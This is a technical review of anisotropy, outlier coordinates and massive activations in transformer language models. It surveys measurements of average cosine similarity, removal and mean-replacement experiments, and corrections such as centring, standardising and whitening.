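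Bihani and Rayz (2021), in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, measured how much variance the ten largest principal components held in each layer of four models. In GPT-2, these components held up to 97 per cent of the variance, and in the middle layers most of it lay along the first component. In BERT they held only 17 to 24 per cent, although a single coordinate supplies most of BERT's average cosine. XLNet's variance was also fairly spread out until the last layer, where the first component held 66.1 per cent. ELECTRA had a low average cosine even though its activations formed a few dense, widely separated groups.

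BERT's dominant coordinate nevertheless drives the differences between cosines as well as their average. When Timkey and van Schijndel recomputed the cosines in layer 11 without it, the new values explained under 5 per cent of the variation in the old ones. An offset can have this effect because it magnifies the influence of small deviations on the cosine. Suppose one coordinate is always 9 or 11, and the other coordinates have a combined length of 10 and are unrelated between inputs. The cosine of two such vectors ranges from 0.45 to 0.55 depending on that coordinate alone. Centring the coordinate changes its values to −1 and 1 without changing their variance, and the cosine then ranges from −0.01 to 0.01.

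### Current open models

Later measurements of larger models mostly give higher averages, and these vary across layers differently than in GPT-2. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that in Llama models the average jumped in the second layer, fell back, stayed fairly stable through the middle layers and, with one exception, rose again towards the end. It also tested a variant of Sheared-Llama-1.3B whose tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. This change raised the average similarity, although Bihani and Rayz had found less anisotropy in bidirectional models.

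Several 2026 papers report values close to 1. For Gemma-3 1B, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* reports 0.997 in the base model and 0.982 after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The room above the floor is therefore six times larger after tuning, at 0.018 compared with 0.003. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measured averages above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* reports averages for three models trained on programming code. The lowest average in any layer was 0.74 in CodeLlama, 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 in StarEncoder. The best constant predictor scores the square root of the average, so it would score at least 0.86 in every layer of all three models.

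The broadest of these surveys, by Holmström and colleagues in September 2026, covered 21 base models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They fed in 1,012 sentences in each of ten languages, took 10,000 tokens per language and compared 5,000 random pairs at each layer. The average similarity exceeded 0.85 in the middle layers of every model, although in XGLM-4.5B it also dipped to 0.57 partway through. In four of the five families, it rose quickly after the input, stayed high through most of the layers and fell sharply in the last two, where GPT-2's average had been highest.

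They also counted how many principal components it took to cover 98 per cent of the variance. Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B both had an average cosine of 0.99, but Qwen3-8B needed two components and OPT-6.7B needed 3,477 of its 4,096. (Two was the minimum the procedure allowed, so one may have been enough.) In OPT-6.7B the high cosine comes from an offset, which centring removes. In Qwen3-8B a method that recovered only two directions would still reach an FVE of 0.98 after centring. Because the average cosine doesn't distinguish these cases, *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) also reports IsoScore, which depends only on how the variance is spread and not on the mean.

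Instruction tuning can concentrate the variance in fewer components. In BLOOM-560M, 20 components covered 98 per cent of the variance, but two were enough in its instruction-tuned version. Both counts are from the layer where Holmström and colleagues' measure of sharing between languages peaked. In Gemma-3 1B, however, instruction tuning slightly lowered the average cosine. A baseline measured on a base model may therefore be wrong for the chat model built from it.

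In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured the variance of single coordinates in three instruction-following models, using tokens in the text of a request.

| Model | Largest coordinate's share of variance | Participation ratio | Participation ratio after standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 1.5 | 89 |
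| OLMo-3-7B | 1.4% | 43 | 94 |

The variance shares of single coordinates understate the concentration. With a participation ratio of 1.5, the first principal component must hold at least 1/1.5, or 67 per cent, of the variance, more than twice the share of Llama's largest coordinate. If both figures describe the same activations, the dominant direction must be spread over several coordinates that vary together. In Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all the variance lies along one such direction. Delisle and Tan found similar concentration in the ten models they tested.

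### Massive activations and token position

The coordinates that vary together are those with massive activations. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) identifies three such coordinates in each of three models, with values 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size. They are 447, 378 and 138 in GPT-2; 130, 357 and 966 in Pythia; and 788, 1384 and 4062 in Llama. Coordinate 788 also holds 32 per cent of the variance in Reblitz-Richardson's measurement of Llama-3.1-8B.

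*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these values through models of the Llama and Qwen families. One or two early layers add them to the residual stream, and they stay nearly constant until one or a few late layers cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, they appear in layer 7 of 36 and disappear in the last two layers. The affected coordinates always spike together in almost fixed proportions, so they form a single direction. Only a few tokens have these values.

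Those few tokens can still dominate the variance, because variance depends on squared length. Suppose one token in a thousand has an activation of length 100, always in the same direction, and the others have length 1. The long activations add 0.001 × 100² = 10 to the average squared length and the others add about 1, so roughly 90 per cent of the variance lies along that one direction. The average cosine of random pairs would hardly change, because about 99.8 per cent of pairs contain no such token. Massive activations can therefore explain why two components cover nearly all the variance in Qwen3-8B, but its average cosine of 0.99 requires an offset shared by ordinary tokens too.

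Measured values depend on which token positions a researcher includes. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates with the highest variance often took distinct values on full stops and on the first token of a text. In most layers of RoBERTa, first tokens had an average cosine above 0.99 with each other, compared with 0.564 for tokens elsewhere. Reblitz-Richardson also measured activations at the last token of the request, using 240 texts per model. The participation ratio there was 42 in Qwen2.5-7B and 97 in Llama-3.1-8B, so no single direction could have held more than about 15 per cent of the variance in Qwen or 10 per cent in Llama. At the control token just before the model's answer, where Reblitz-Richardson looked for the decision to refuse, the ratio in Llama was only 10. Coordinate 788 did not cause this low ratio, since the variance was concentrated in a few directions and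 no single coordinate dominated.

These measurements don't show whether a model uses its dominant directions. A coordinate with a value of 3,000 can have little effect on a later layer if that layer's weights for it are close to zero, and a coordinate that barely varies can have a large effect. Testing whether the model uses a direction requires changing the activations and measuring how the model's predictions change.

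### Where the shared directions come from

The oldest explanation is token frequency. Each training step raises the probability of the token that came next and lowers the probability of every other token, which pushes the other tokens' vectors away from the current activation. Rare tokens almost never come next, so training repeatedly pushes their vectors in a consistent direction. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) traces this explanation to Gao and colleagues (2019) and Biś and colleagues (2021). Biś and colleagues found that subtracting the mean left activations almost evenly spread. Bihani and Rayz also found word frequency clearly visible in the top two components of BERT and XLNet, though not in those of GPT-2 or ELECTRA.

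Godey and colleagues tested whether token frequency fully explains anisotropy by measuring models that read and predict characters or bytes, which have no long list of rare tokens. These models were also anisotropic, some more so than ordinary ones. Most of the speech and image transformers they tested were anisotropic too, and every layer of the speech models had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2.

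They proposed that self-attention itself is a cause of the shared directions. Attention takes dot products between a query vector at one token and key vectors at others, and it puts most of its weight on a few tokens only if some of these products are large. A shared offset in the queries and keys makes large products easier to reach. In an untrained transformer layer, the outputs were slightly more alike than the inputs, and adding a common offset to the inputs made attention more concentrated. Across checkpoints saved during BERT's training, the average query and the average key drifted into similar or opposite directions while attention became more concentrated. These changes occurred together in one model, but the measurements don't establish which causes the other.

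Self-attention cannot be the only cause of anisotropy, because Ethayarajh also found anisotropy in ELMo, which does not use self-attention. Self-attention does not always cause anisotropy either. Godey and colleagues' own survey included an image transformer, MiT, whose activations were spread evenly, and another, ViT, with low average cosines in every layer. When every activation is scaled to length one, a high average cosine always implies a shared offset. Godey and colleagues reported that in some models the average cosine did not track the length of the mean activation, and took this as a sign that a shared offset was not always responsible, but lengthening all the activations also lengthens the mean without changing the cosines.

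Massive activations have different explanations, which centre on the first token. Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, massive activations appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. This order makes it unlikely that the sink produces them. Sun and colleagues describe how massive activations could help produce the sink. Each layer first scales its input to a standard length, and when a few coordinates are enormous, this shrinks all the others to almost nothing. The result is nearly the same vector for every text, and attention heads can learn to use it as a fixed target. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) cites a 2025 theory by Queipo-de Llano and colleagues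 that massive activations also cause "compression valleys", which are middle layers whose activations occupy unusually few directions.

Sun and colleagues trace the large values to the feed-forward part of an early layer, which processes each token separately. It multiplies two weighted sums of the same input, so when an input lines up with a particular direction, the output grows with the square of the match. Several output coordinates respond to almost the same direction, so they spike together. This explanation relies on the assumption that a curved function applied to one of the sums is nearly linear for these tokens. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the assumption holds for only a few models. It finds instead that massive activations appear once a single input coordinate passes a threshold, which lies above the usual values in some models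 and below them in others.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that the training algorithm Adam makes the large values line up with single coordinates, because they ruled out two other causes in a model with 200 million parameters. They first replaced the standard normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike, and the outliers remained. They then rotated the trained model's internal coordinates, which barely changed its predictions and so ruled out rounding errors in its calculations. These experiments do not explain why a direction is large in the first place. Holmström and colleagues mention a modified optimiser, Coupled Adam, that suppresses anisotropy, which would make Adam partly responsible for the size as well.

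In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose that training mostly strengthens directions along which activations already vary. At several points during training, they estimated a few such directions and compared them with the gradient, which determines how each update changes the model. These directions captured far more of the gradient than an equal number of perpendicular ones. They also connect the effect to token frequency. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less between checkpoints than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and movement. In two EuroBERT models, trained on a more balanced mix of languages and with a different objective, the correlations were only about −0.2 and 0.1. The gradient results are consistent with a self-reinforcing process, but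 they do not show what would happen if training could not favour those directions.

Sun and colleagues provide direct evidence that massive activations, at least, are not inherent to transformers. They report that changing where a model normalises its activations can suppress massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text, and that attention sinks survive the change. Llama and Qwen, the models with the largest outliers, normalise the input to each part of a layer but not what that part adds to the residual stream. According to Reblitz-Richardson, OLMo-3 normalises what each part adds but not its input, which limits how much any one part can add at once, and its largest coordinate held just 1.4 per cent of the variance. OLMo-3's training data also differs from that of Llama and Qwen, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of normalisation. Suppressing massive activations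 does not necessarily remove the offset shared by ordinary tokens either, since OPT-6.7B had an average cosine of 0.99 without any concentration of variance.

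## Removal experiments: do the dominant directions matter to the model?

A removal experiment replaces part of an activation with a fixed value to test how much the similarity scores and the model's predictions depend on that part. A large coordinate can strongly affect the scores but have little effect on the predictions, because later layers may give it little weight.

### The effect on similarity scores

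Timkey and van Schijndel first tested how much the dominant coordinates affect the similarity scores. Using the same token pairs as when they split the average cosine by coordinate, they dropped the coordinate that contributed most and recomputed the cosines. They did the same with the top three and the top five coordinates dropped. Each time they measured r², the share of the variation in the original cosines that the new ones account for. An r² near 1 means that the same pairs look similar with or without the dropped coordinates, while an r² near 0 means that those coordinates almost entirely determined which pairs looked similar.

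| Model and layer | r², one dropped | r², three dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Word2Vec | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.987 | 0.954 |

In layer 11 of GPT-2, three coordinates contribute about equally to the average cosine, so dropping one changed little and dropping all three changed a lot. In the embeddings that enter the first layer, r² stayed above 0.99 for GPT-2, BERT and XLNet even with three coordinates dropped, so the cosines' dependence on a few coordinates develops with depth. The figures for five dropped coordinates match those for three to the last decimal in every transformer layer listed, but not in Word2Vec or GloVe, so one set may have been copied by mistake. A low r²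 doesn't show whether the cosines are better with or without the dropped coordinates, which has to be judged against an outside standard such as human ratings of word similarity.

### The effect on predictions in late layers

In a second experiment, Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. The KL divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p is the probability the intact model gives a token and q is the probability the altered model gives it. It is 0 when the predictions are identical. They averaged it over 10,000 predictions, then compared each coordinate's share of the total effect with its share of the average cosine.

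In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch was weaker in BERT's final layer. Each coordinate's effect is measured as a share of the total across all 768 coordinates, so even one with five times the average influence would have a share of only 5/768, or 0.7 per cent. A small share therefore does not mean that the dominant coordinates matter less than others. Timkey and van Schijndel note that zeroing a dominant coordinate often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one did.

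A huge coordinate in a language model's final activation can have little effect on its prediction. The model multiplies the final activation by a matrix to get one raw score per token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 2 and 1 give the same prediction as 102 and 101. If a coordinate's weights are nearly equal for all tokens, its size makes little difference to the prediction, although it may determine almost all of the cosine similarity.

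### Removing coordinates from every layer

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found that removing a few coordinates throughout the network severely damaged the model. Each BERT layer ends with a normalisation step that multiplies every coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. In BERT-base, they found two coordinates, 308 and 381, where both the factor and the constant were unusually large in at least half the layers. They set the factors and constants for these two coordinates to zero in all 12 layers, which changed 48 of the model's 110 million parameters.

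Removing two coordinates raised BERT's loss on predicting hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53 (lower is better). Removing random pairs of other coordinates gave an average loss of 2.31. RoBERTa's loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85, and XLNet's rose from 5.2 to 8.4 with two coordinates removed. After the removal, the activations were fairly evenly spread, so the removed coordinates probably include those that dominate cosine similarity.

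Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the BERT experiment with five fine-tuned models (models trained further on a particular task). On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, removing the outliers reduced accuracy from 84.5 to 58.4 per cent, while removing random pairs of coordinates had no effect. However, they counted a coordinate as an outlier only if removing it did at least five times the usual damage. The experiment therefore confirms that such coordinates exist, but it cannot show how often a large coordinate matters.

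These results are compatible with the small effects in late layers. Kovaleva and colleagues found that removing the two coordinates from BERT's last layer alone did not disrupt the model, and that the damage grew as they also removed them from more of the earlier layers. A coordinate removed in the last layer can affect only the final readout, while one removed earlier also affects attention and normalisation in every later layer.

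The damage does not prove that the coordinates held information about the task. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed both coordinates before fine-tuning, no task lost more than 2.9 points, compared with up to 44.1 points when they removed them from models already fine-tuned. The model either had what the tasks required elsewhere or could relearn it. Much of the damage in the fine-tuned models may have occurred because later layers received values far outside their usual range.

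Puccetti and colleagues did find that the two coordinates vary with the input. The coordinates' size correlated with how often the current token appears in the training data, most strongly in the middle layers for coordinate 381 and in the early layers for coordinate 308. But a token's frequency is the same in every sentence, so a coordinate that tracked only frequency would carry no information about context. In an example they plotted, removing the two coordinates also eliminated BERT's heavy attention to punctuation and special marker tokens.

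### Replacing with zero or with the mean

All the experiments on predictions so far replaced values with zero, which cannot distinguish a constant from a value that carries information about the input. Suppose a coordinate is always 100 and a later layer subtracts 100 from it before using the result. Setting the coordinate to zero gives that layer −100 instead of 0, which could badly damage the prediction, while setting it to its mean changes nothing. Now suppose the coordinate is 101 for positive reviews and 99 for negative ones. Zeroing does about as much damage as before, but setting the coordinate to its mean removes its information about sentiment. Mean replacement therefore tests whether the model relies on how the value varies, rather than on the value being there at all, which is what zeroing tests.

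In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested both zeroing massive activations and replacing them with their means. In LLaMA2-7B, these activations occupy two coordinates and appear on the first token and on the first full stop or line break, so a text contains at most four. The team changed the values once, at the layer where they first appear, and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Zeroing the four values raised perplexity from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five tests from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Setting them to their means left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94 per cent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect.

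*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on newer models. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The first row is from Sun, Chen and colleagues, and the rest are from Owen and colleagues.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
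| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Replacing massive activations with their mean values did no harm in any of the eight models. Setting them to zero had effects ranging from total collapse to almost none, even within the Gemma family, and Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would collapse. So massive activations work as fixed constants, and models differ in how much they depend on them.

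Fixing the largest value in LLaMA2-7B at its mean hardly changes the model's predictions, but it would greatly worsen a reconstruction score that adds up squared errors. The value averaged 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of 141, so the replacement introduces an average squared error of about 20,000 on the tokens where the value occurs. An activation whose 4,096 coordinates all had the median size of 0.2 would have a squared length of only 164. A method could also earn a high score by reproducing variation that makes little difference to the model.

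Mean replacement preserves information about which tokens have massive activations. Owen and colleagues changed only the tokens that already had them, using separate means for first tokens and later ones. In most models, massive activations mark the start of the text and its punctuation, but in Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models they also appeared on words such as "polished" and "cold". The experiments therefore show that the size of the values is uninformative, but they do not show whether their location is also uninformative.

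Large coordinates in the last layer can also behave like constants. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied coordinates that take extreme values for at least half of all inputs, unlike massive activations, which occur on only a few tokens. They found 4 to 38 such coordinates in each of eight models. Zeroing all of them together lowered next-token accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent in Pythia-12B and from 49.9 to 32.2 per cent in Qwen-14B. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, zeroing the extreme coordinates also made almost no difference to accuracy.

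To see what these coordinates do, Macocco and colleagues split each logit into a part from the extreme coordinates and a part from all the others. In Pythia-12B, the extreme coordinates raised the logit of "the" by about the same amount whether or not "the" was a sensible next word. The model correctly predicted "States" because the other coordinates outweighed this increase. Five of the eight models showed this pattern, a standing bias towards common words that the other coordinates have to correct. In OPT-13B, the contributions of the extreme coordinates added up to about zero, which would explain why removing them did so little harm.

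### Evidence for task information

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, dispute the view that dominant coordinates contribute little. They fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For each model, they then kept only the highest-variance coordinate and used 500 training examples to choose a single cut-off value separating the two answers.

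In GPT-2, this one coordinate nearly matched the whole model, with an average accuracy of 79.7 per cent compared with 81.9. On film reviews, the two differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. ALBERT also did well, but BERT's accuracy fell from 83.6 to 69.4 per cent and RoBERTa's from 88.2 to 71.2. Pythia-410M's accuracy stayed the same or improved on one task but fell to 47.7 per cent, no better than guessing, on another.

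The experiment keeps one coordinate instead of removing it, so it shows that the coordinate is sufficient for a task, not that the model needs it. Other coordinates may hold the same answer. In BERT, the fifth-largest outlier coordinate was almost as accurate as the full model on a task where the largest one did poorly. Fine-tuning also trains the model to separate the two answers, and the model may do so using the coordinates that already vary most. Rudman and colleagues found that GPT-2's three largest outlier coordinates were the same before and after fine-tuning, which fits this explanation. Their result doesn't show that the coordinates held this information in the original model.

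Not every dominant coordinate is disposable, even though the variation of a massive activation is useless for some purposes. In fine-tuned GPT-2, the coordinate with the most variance is informative about the input, and a correction that removed it from a similarity score would discard a clear signal of the answer.

### Changing angle and length separately

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between activations, so it matters whether the model also uses their length. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B with questions such as which month comes four months after March. They averaged the activations at the end of the prompt for each month the model predicted. They then either turned an activation to point along another month's average while keeping its length,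 or rescaled it to that month's typical length while keeping its direction.

Changing the angle moved the prediction towards the new month in roughly the last third of the layers, while changing the length had no effect in any layer. But if the typical lengths for different months are similar, changing the length barely alters the activation, so the experiment compares a large change with a small one.

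Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, avoided this problem by making both changes move the activation the same distance. They altered every token's activation in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, either by rotating it in a random direction or by rescaling it (making it longer or shorter). At a distance of 5, about a quarter of an activation's usual length, rotation raised the loss by 3.76 from a baseline of 4.11, and rescaling raised it by 0.70. Rescaling did more damage on a test of subject-verb agreement, lowering accuracy from 89.5 to 69.1 per cent, while rotation lowered it to 87.9.

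Both changes barely affect cosine similarity. If a rotation moves an activation of length 20 by a distance of 5, its cosine with the original is still 1 − 25/800 = 0.97, and rescaling leaves the cosine at exactly 1. Yet the loss nearly doubled with a cosine of 0.97 at each step, and grammatical accuracy fell by 20 points with a cosine of 1. This damage built up over eight layers, so it does not show the effect of a single replacement.

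Whether rotating or rescaling activations does more harm varies by model. In OPT-1.3B, rotation again raised the loss much more than rescaling. In TinyLlama-1.1B, Vardhan and Teja found that rescaling was about five times as harmful as rotation at small distances. They suspect the type of normalisation, because TinyLlama scales activations by their overall size without first subtracting the mean of their coordinates. But Haim and McNamee's three models use the same type and showed no effect of length, so normalisation alone cannot explain the difference.

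### Where the studies still disagree

Part of the dispute over whether dominant directions are noise, fixed biases or task information comes from grouping massive activations with "outlier features", which are coordinates that are large on many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues compared them in two LLaMA2 models. They found 10 outlier features in one model and 25 in the other, and none shared a coordinate with a massive activation. The mean-replacement results therefore support the fixed-bias account for massive activations but leave it open for coordinates that are large on most tokens. Macocco and colleagues support a similar account for some of these coordinates by analysing logits, which is a less direct test than replacing the coordinates with their means and checking accuracy.

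The studies also conflict on how removal affects common words. Puccetti and colleagues found that BERT predicted frequent tokens more often without its outlier coordinates, while Macocco and colleagues found that most of the models they tested predicted them less often. The conflict could arise because BERT fills in hidden words using the text on both sides while the newer models predict the next word, or because the two teams selected coordinates differently.

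It is also unclear how well raw cosines reflect what a model will predict. Haim and McNamee compared activations at different tokens of ordinary text and found that, in late layers, activations separated by smaller angles tended to lead to more similar predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosines in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet depended mostly on coordinates with little influence on predictions. The two studies used different models, and neither measured both how angles relate to predictions and how much the dominant coordinates influence predictions. Recomputing the angles without the dominant coordinates in the models Haim and McNamee used would show whether those coordinates strengthen or weaken the link between angles and predictions.

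## Tests of the corrections: centring, standardising, projecting out and whitening

Centring lowers the average cosine whatever the vectors encode, so a correction has to be tested against something known about the inputs independently of their vectors. This is usually a set of human ratings of how similar two words or sentences are in meaning. If correcting the vectors brings their cosines closer to the ratings, the dominant directions had been obscuring information about meaning.

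### Agreement with human ratings of words

Timkey and van Schijndel used four datasets of word pairs, each pair with an average human rating. People had rated the words without context, so the researchers averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, which left them with 1,894 words and 4,577 pairs. For each layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, they calculated the Spearman correlation between cosines and ratings, which measures how closely the two agree on the order of the pairs. They compared the raw activations with activations corrected in four ways: centring, standardising, projecting out the top seven principal components after centring, and replacing each coordinate's value with its rank within the activation.

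Standardising did best, and it improved on the raw activations everywhere except in BERT's early layers. After standardising, cosines in the late layers agreed with human ratings about as well as those in the middle layers, or better. The late layers had therefore kept general information about word meaning, but a few coordinates had obscured it. Earlier work had found that cosines in the final layers hardly agreed with the ratings, which suggested that these layers had lost the information.

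Centring alone helped in most models but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. In those layers, one to three coordinates have an exceptionally high variance as well as a large mean. Centring doesn't change the variance, so these coordinates still determine which pairs look similar. Standardising equalises the variance across coordinates.

Projecting out seven components generally worked but gave poor results in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. In RoBERTa, removing only the first component worked better, presumably because some of the other six held information about meaning. In GPT-2's final layer, removing any number of components made no significant difference. Timkey and van Schijndel do not explain this, but it could happen if variance falls steeply from one component to the next. If each component has half the variance of the one before, the first holds half of the total.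 Once that is removed, the second holds half of what remains, so one component still dominates however many are removed.

Ranking the coordinates within each activation improved the correlation in every layer of all four models, and it needs no corpus. In an activation with 768 coordinates, the largest value becomes 768, however extreme it was. Once the ranks are centred, that coordinate contributes about 0.4 per cent of the squared length, three times an equal share. But a coordinate that is always the largest gets the top rank for every input, so ranking preserves part of the shared offset. This may be why ranking often did less well than standardising or projecting out.

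These ratings test only one use of similarity scores. A coordinate could strongly affect a model's predictions and still be irrelevant to whether two words have similar meanings. Averaging over hundreds of sentences also removes most of the information about context, which many interpretability methods try to read.

### "All-but-the-Top" and its original results

The idea of removing both the mean and the top components comes from work on older, fixed word vectors. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the length of the mean vector was between a sixth and a half of the average length of the word vectors. After they subtracted the mean, about ten of the 300 directions still had much more variance than the rest. They proposed projecting out roughly one top component for every 100 dimensions as well, and removed three from Word2Vec and two from GloVe.

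On seven sets of word ratings, with correlations multiplied by 100, Mu and Viswanath's correction raised the average by 1.0 point for Word2Vec and 2.4 for GloVe. Only one of the 14 results got worse, which was GloVe's fall from 76.96 to 74.36 on RG65, a small dataset. On sentence similarity, Word2Vec rose from 60.88 to 61.45 and GloVe from 49.19 to 56.76. GloVe had much more room to improve because its vectors were far less evenly spread to begin with. Gains on word analogies averaged only 0.4 points. Mu and Viswanath suggest this is because solving an analogy involves subtracting one word vector from another, which already cancels some of what the vectors share.

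They also found that the top two components largely reflected word frequency. Two words can be equally common without having similar meanings, so removing these components should bring cosines closer to ratings of similarity in meaning. But a researcher studying how a model represents frequency would be deleting the information they need. Removing fine-tuned GPT-2's highest-variance coordinate could likewise delete the task information it contains.

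### A correction applied to research papers

Choi (2026), in *Beyond coauthorship*, applied a related correction to 120,323 papers about transportation. The language model SPECTER2 turned each paper's title and abstract into a vector, and the median cosine between two papers was 0.833. Choi then subtracted the mean, projected out the first principal component and standardised each coordinate, which lowered the median to −0.010.

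Centring probably accounts for most of the fall in similarity. Choi considers the removal of the first component decisive because, in Choi's view, it encodes the mean of the corpus, but centring had already removed the mean, and the component held only 9.6 per cent of the variance. The size of the fall confirms that the papers shared a large offset, but it doesn't show that the corrected similarities are more accurate.

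Choi also tested whether similarity predicted which researchers would later write a paper together, among those with no close link through past coauthors. The test combined the corrected vectors with information about keywords and journals. Pairs with high similarity became coauthors at least 16 times as often as pairs chosen at random, by productivity or by shared journal. The raw vectors did slightly better. Choi's explanation is that a shared offset raises all the cosines while largely preserving the order of a researcher's nearest neighbours. This fits the theory of retrieval, but the comparison doesn't isolate the correction, because the raw version lacked the keywords and journals. Choi kept the correction for maps and clusters of the field, which depend on typical pairs having a similarity near zero.

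### Whitening: evidence for and against

Most recent tests of whitening use text embeddings, which represent a whole sentence or document as one vector. Developers often train embedding models to make cosines reflect meaning, so the results may not carry over to the residual stream.

In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, whitening helped most where the cosines were least informative. Random pairs from GPT-2's last layer had an average cosine of 0.997, and whitening raised the correlation with human word ratings from 0.263 to 0.620 on one dataset and from 0.097 to 0.411 on another. The correlations for BERT and RoBERTa rose by between 0.05 and 0.19. Two models trained to give similar sentences similar vectors had average cosines of only 0.386 and 0.475, and whitening made no significant difference to their correlations with word ratings. Whitening lowered these two models' correlations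 with ratings of sentence similarity from 0.840 to 0.786 and from 0.845 to 0.811, and BERT's from 0.633 to 0.578.

The same paper whitened vectors before testing for bias, which changed whether the result was statistically significant in 22 of 70 cases. Twelve biases disappeared and ten emerged. In GPT-2's raw vectors, weapons were more strongly associated with pleasant words than musical instruments were, and whitening reversed this. The reversed result is more plausible, but for most of the tests there is no independent measure of the model's bias, so the better word scores are only indirect evidence that the whitened bias results are more accurate.

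The benefit of standardising also depends on how anisotropic the vectors are. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) describes a system that trains an audio model to match the vectors of a text model. With plain text as input, the text vectors had an average cosine of 0.946, and standardising them raised a retrieval score from 0.475 to 0.590. With the input format intended for the text model, the average cosine was between 0.61 and 0.64, and standardising raised the score only from 0.593 to 0.626. Changing the format without standardising improved the score about as much as standardising the plain-text vectors did.

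Whitening improved text embeddings from Qwen in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026), but a filter that needed no reference data did better. The filter keeps only some of the directions in the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into predictions.

*Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) compared milder and stronger corrections on five embedding models, using 333 to 462 tasks for each. The table gives the change in the average score in percentage points. All the models produce vectors of length one, so the lengths of their means are directly comparable.

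| Model | Length of mean | Mean direction removed | Mean and top component removed | Mean and top three removed | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.62 | +0.56 | +0.58 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.69 | +0.87 | +0.78 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.14 | −1.79 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.04 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

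Removing the mean direction helped the models with the longest means, and whitening harmed all five models. Removing a random direction changed the scores by at most 0.03 points, so the gains depend on which direction is removed. In three of the models, the top component was almost perpendicular to the mean. Removing that component as well made little difference, which suggests that most of the benefit came from removing the mean. Ren and colleagues also tested removing the mean direction on 38 models. Classification clearly improved in 29 of them and clearly worsened in none, although the team had deliberately favoured models with long means.

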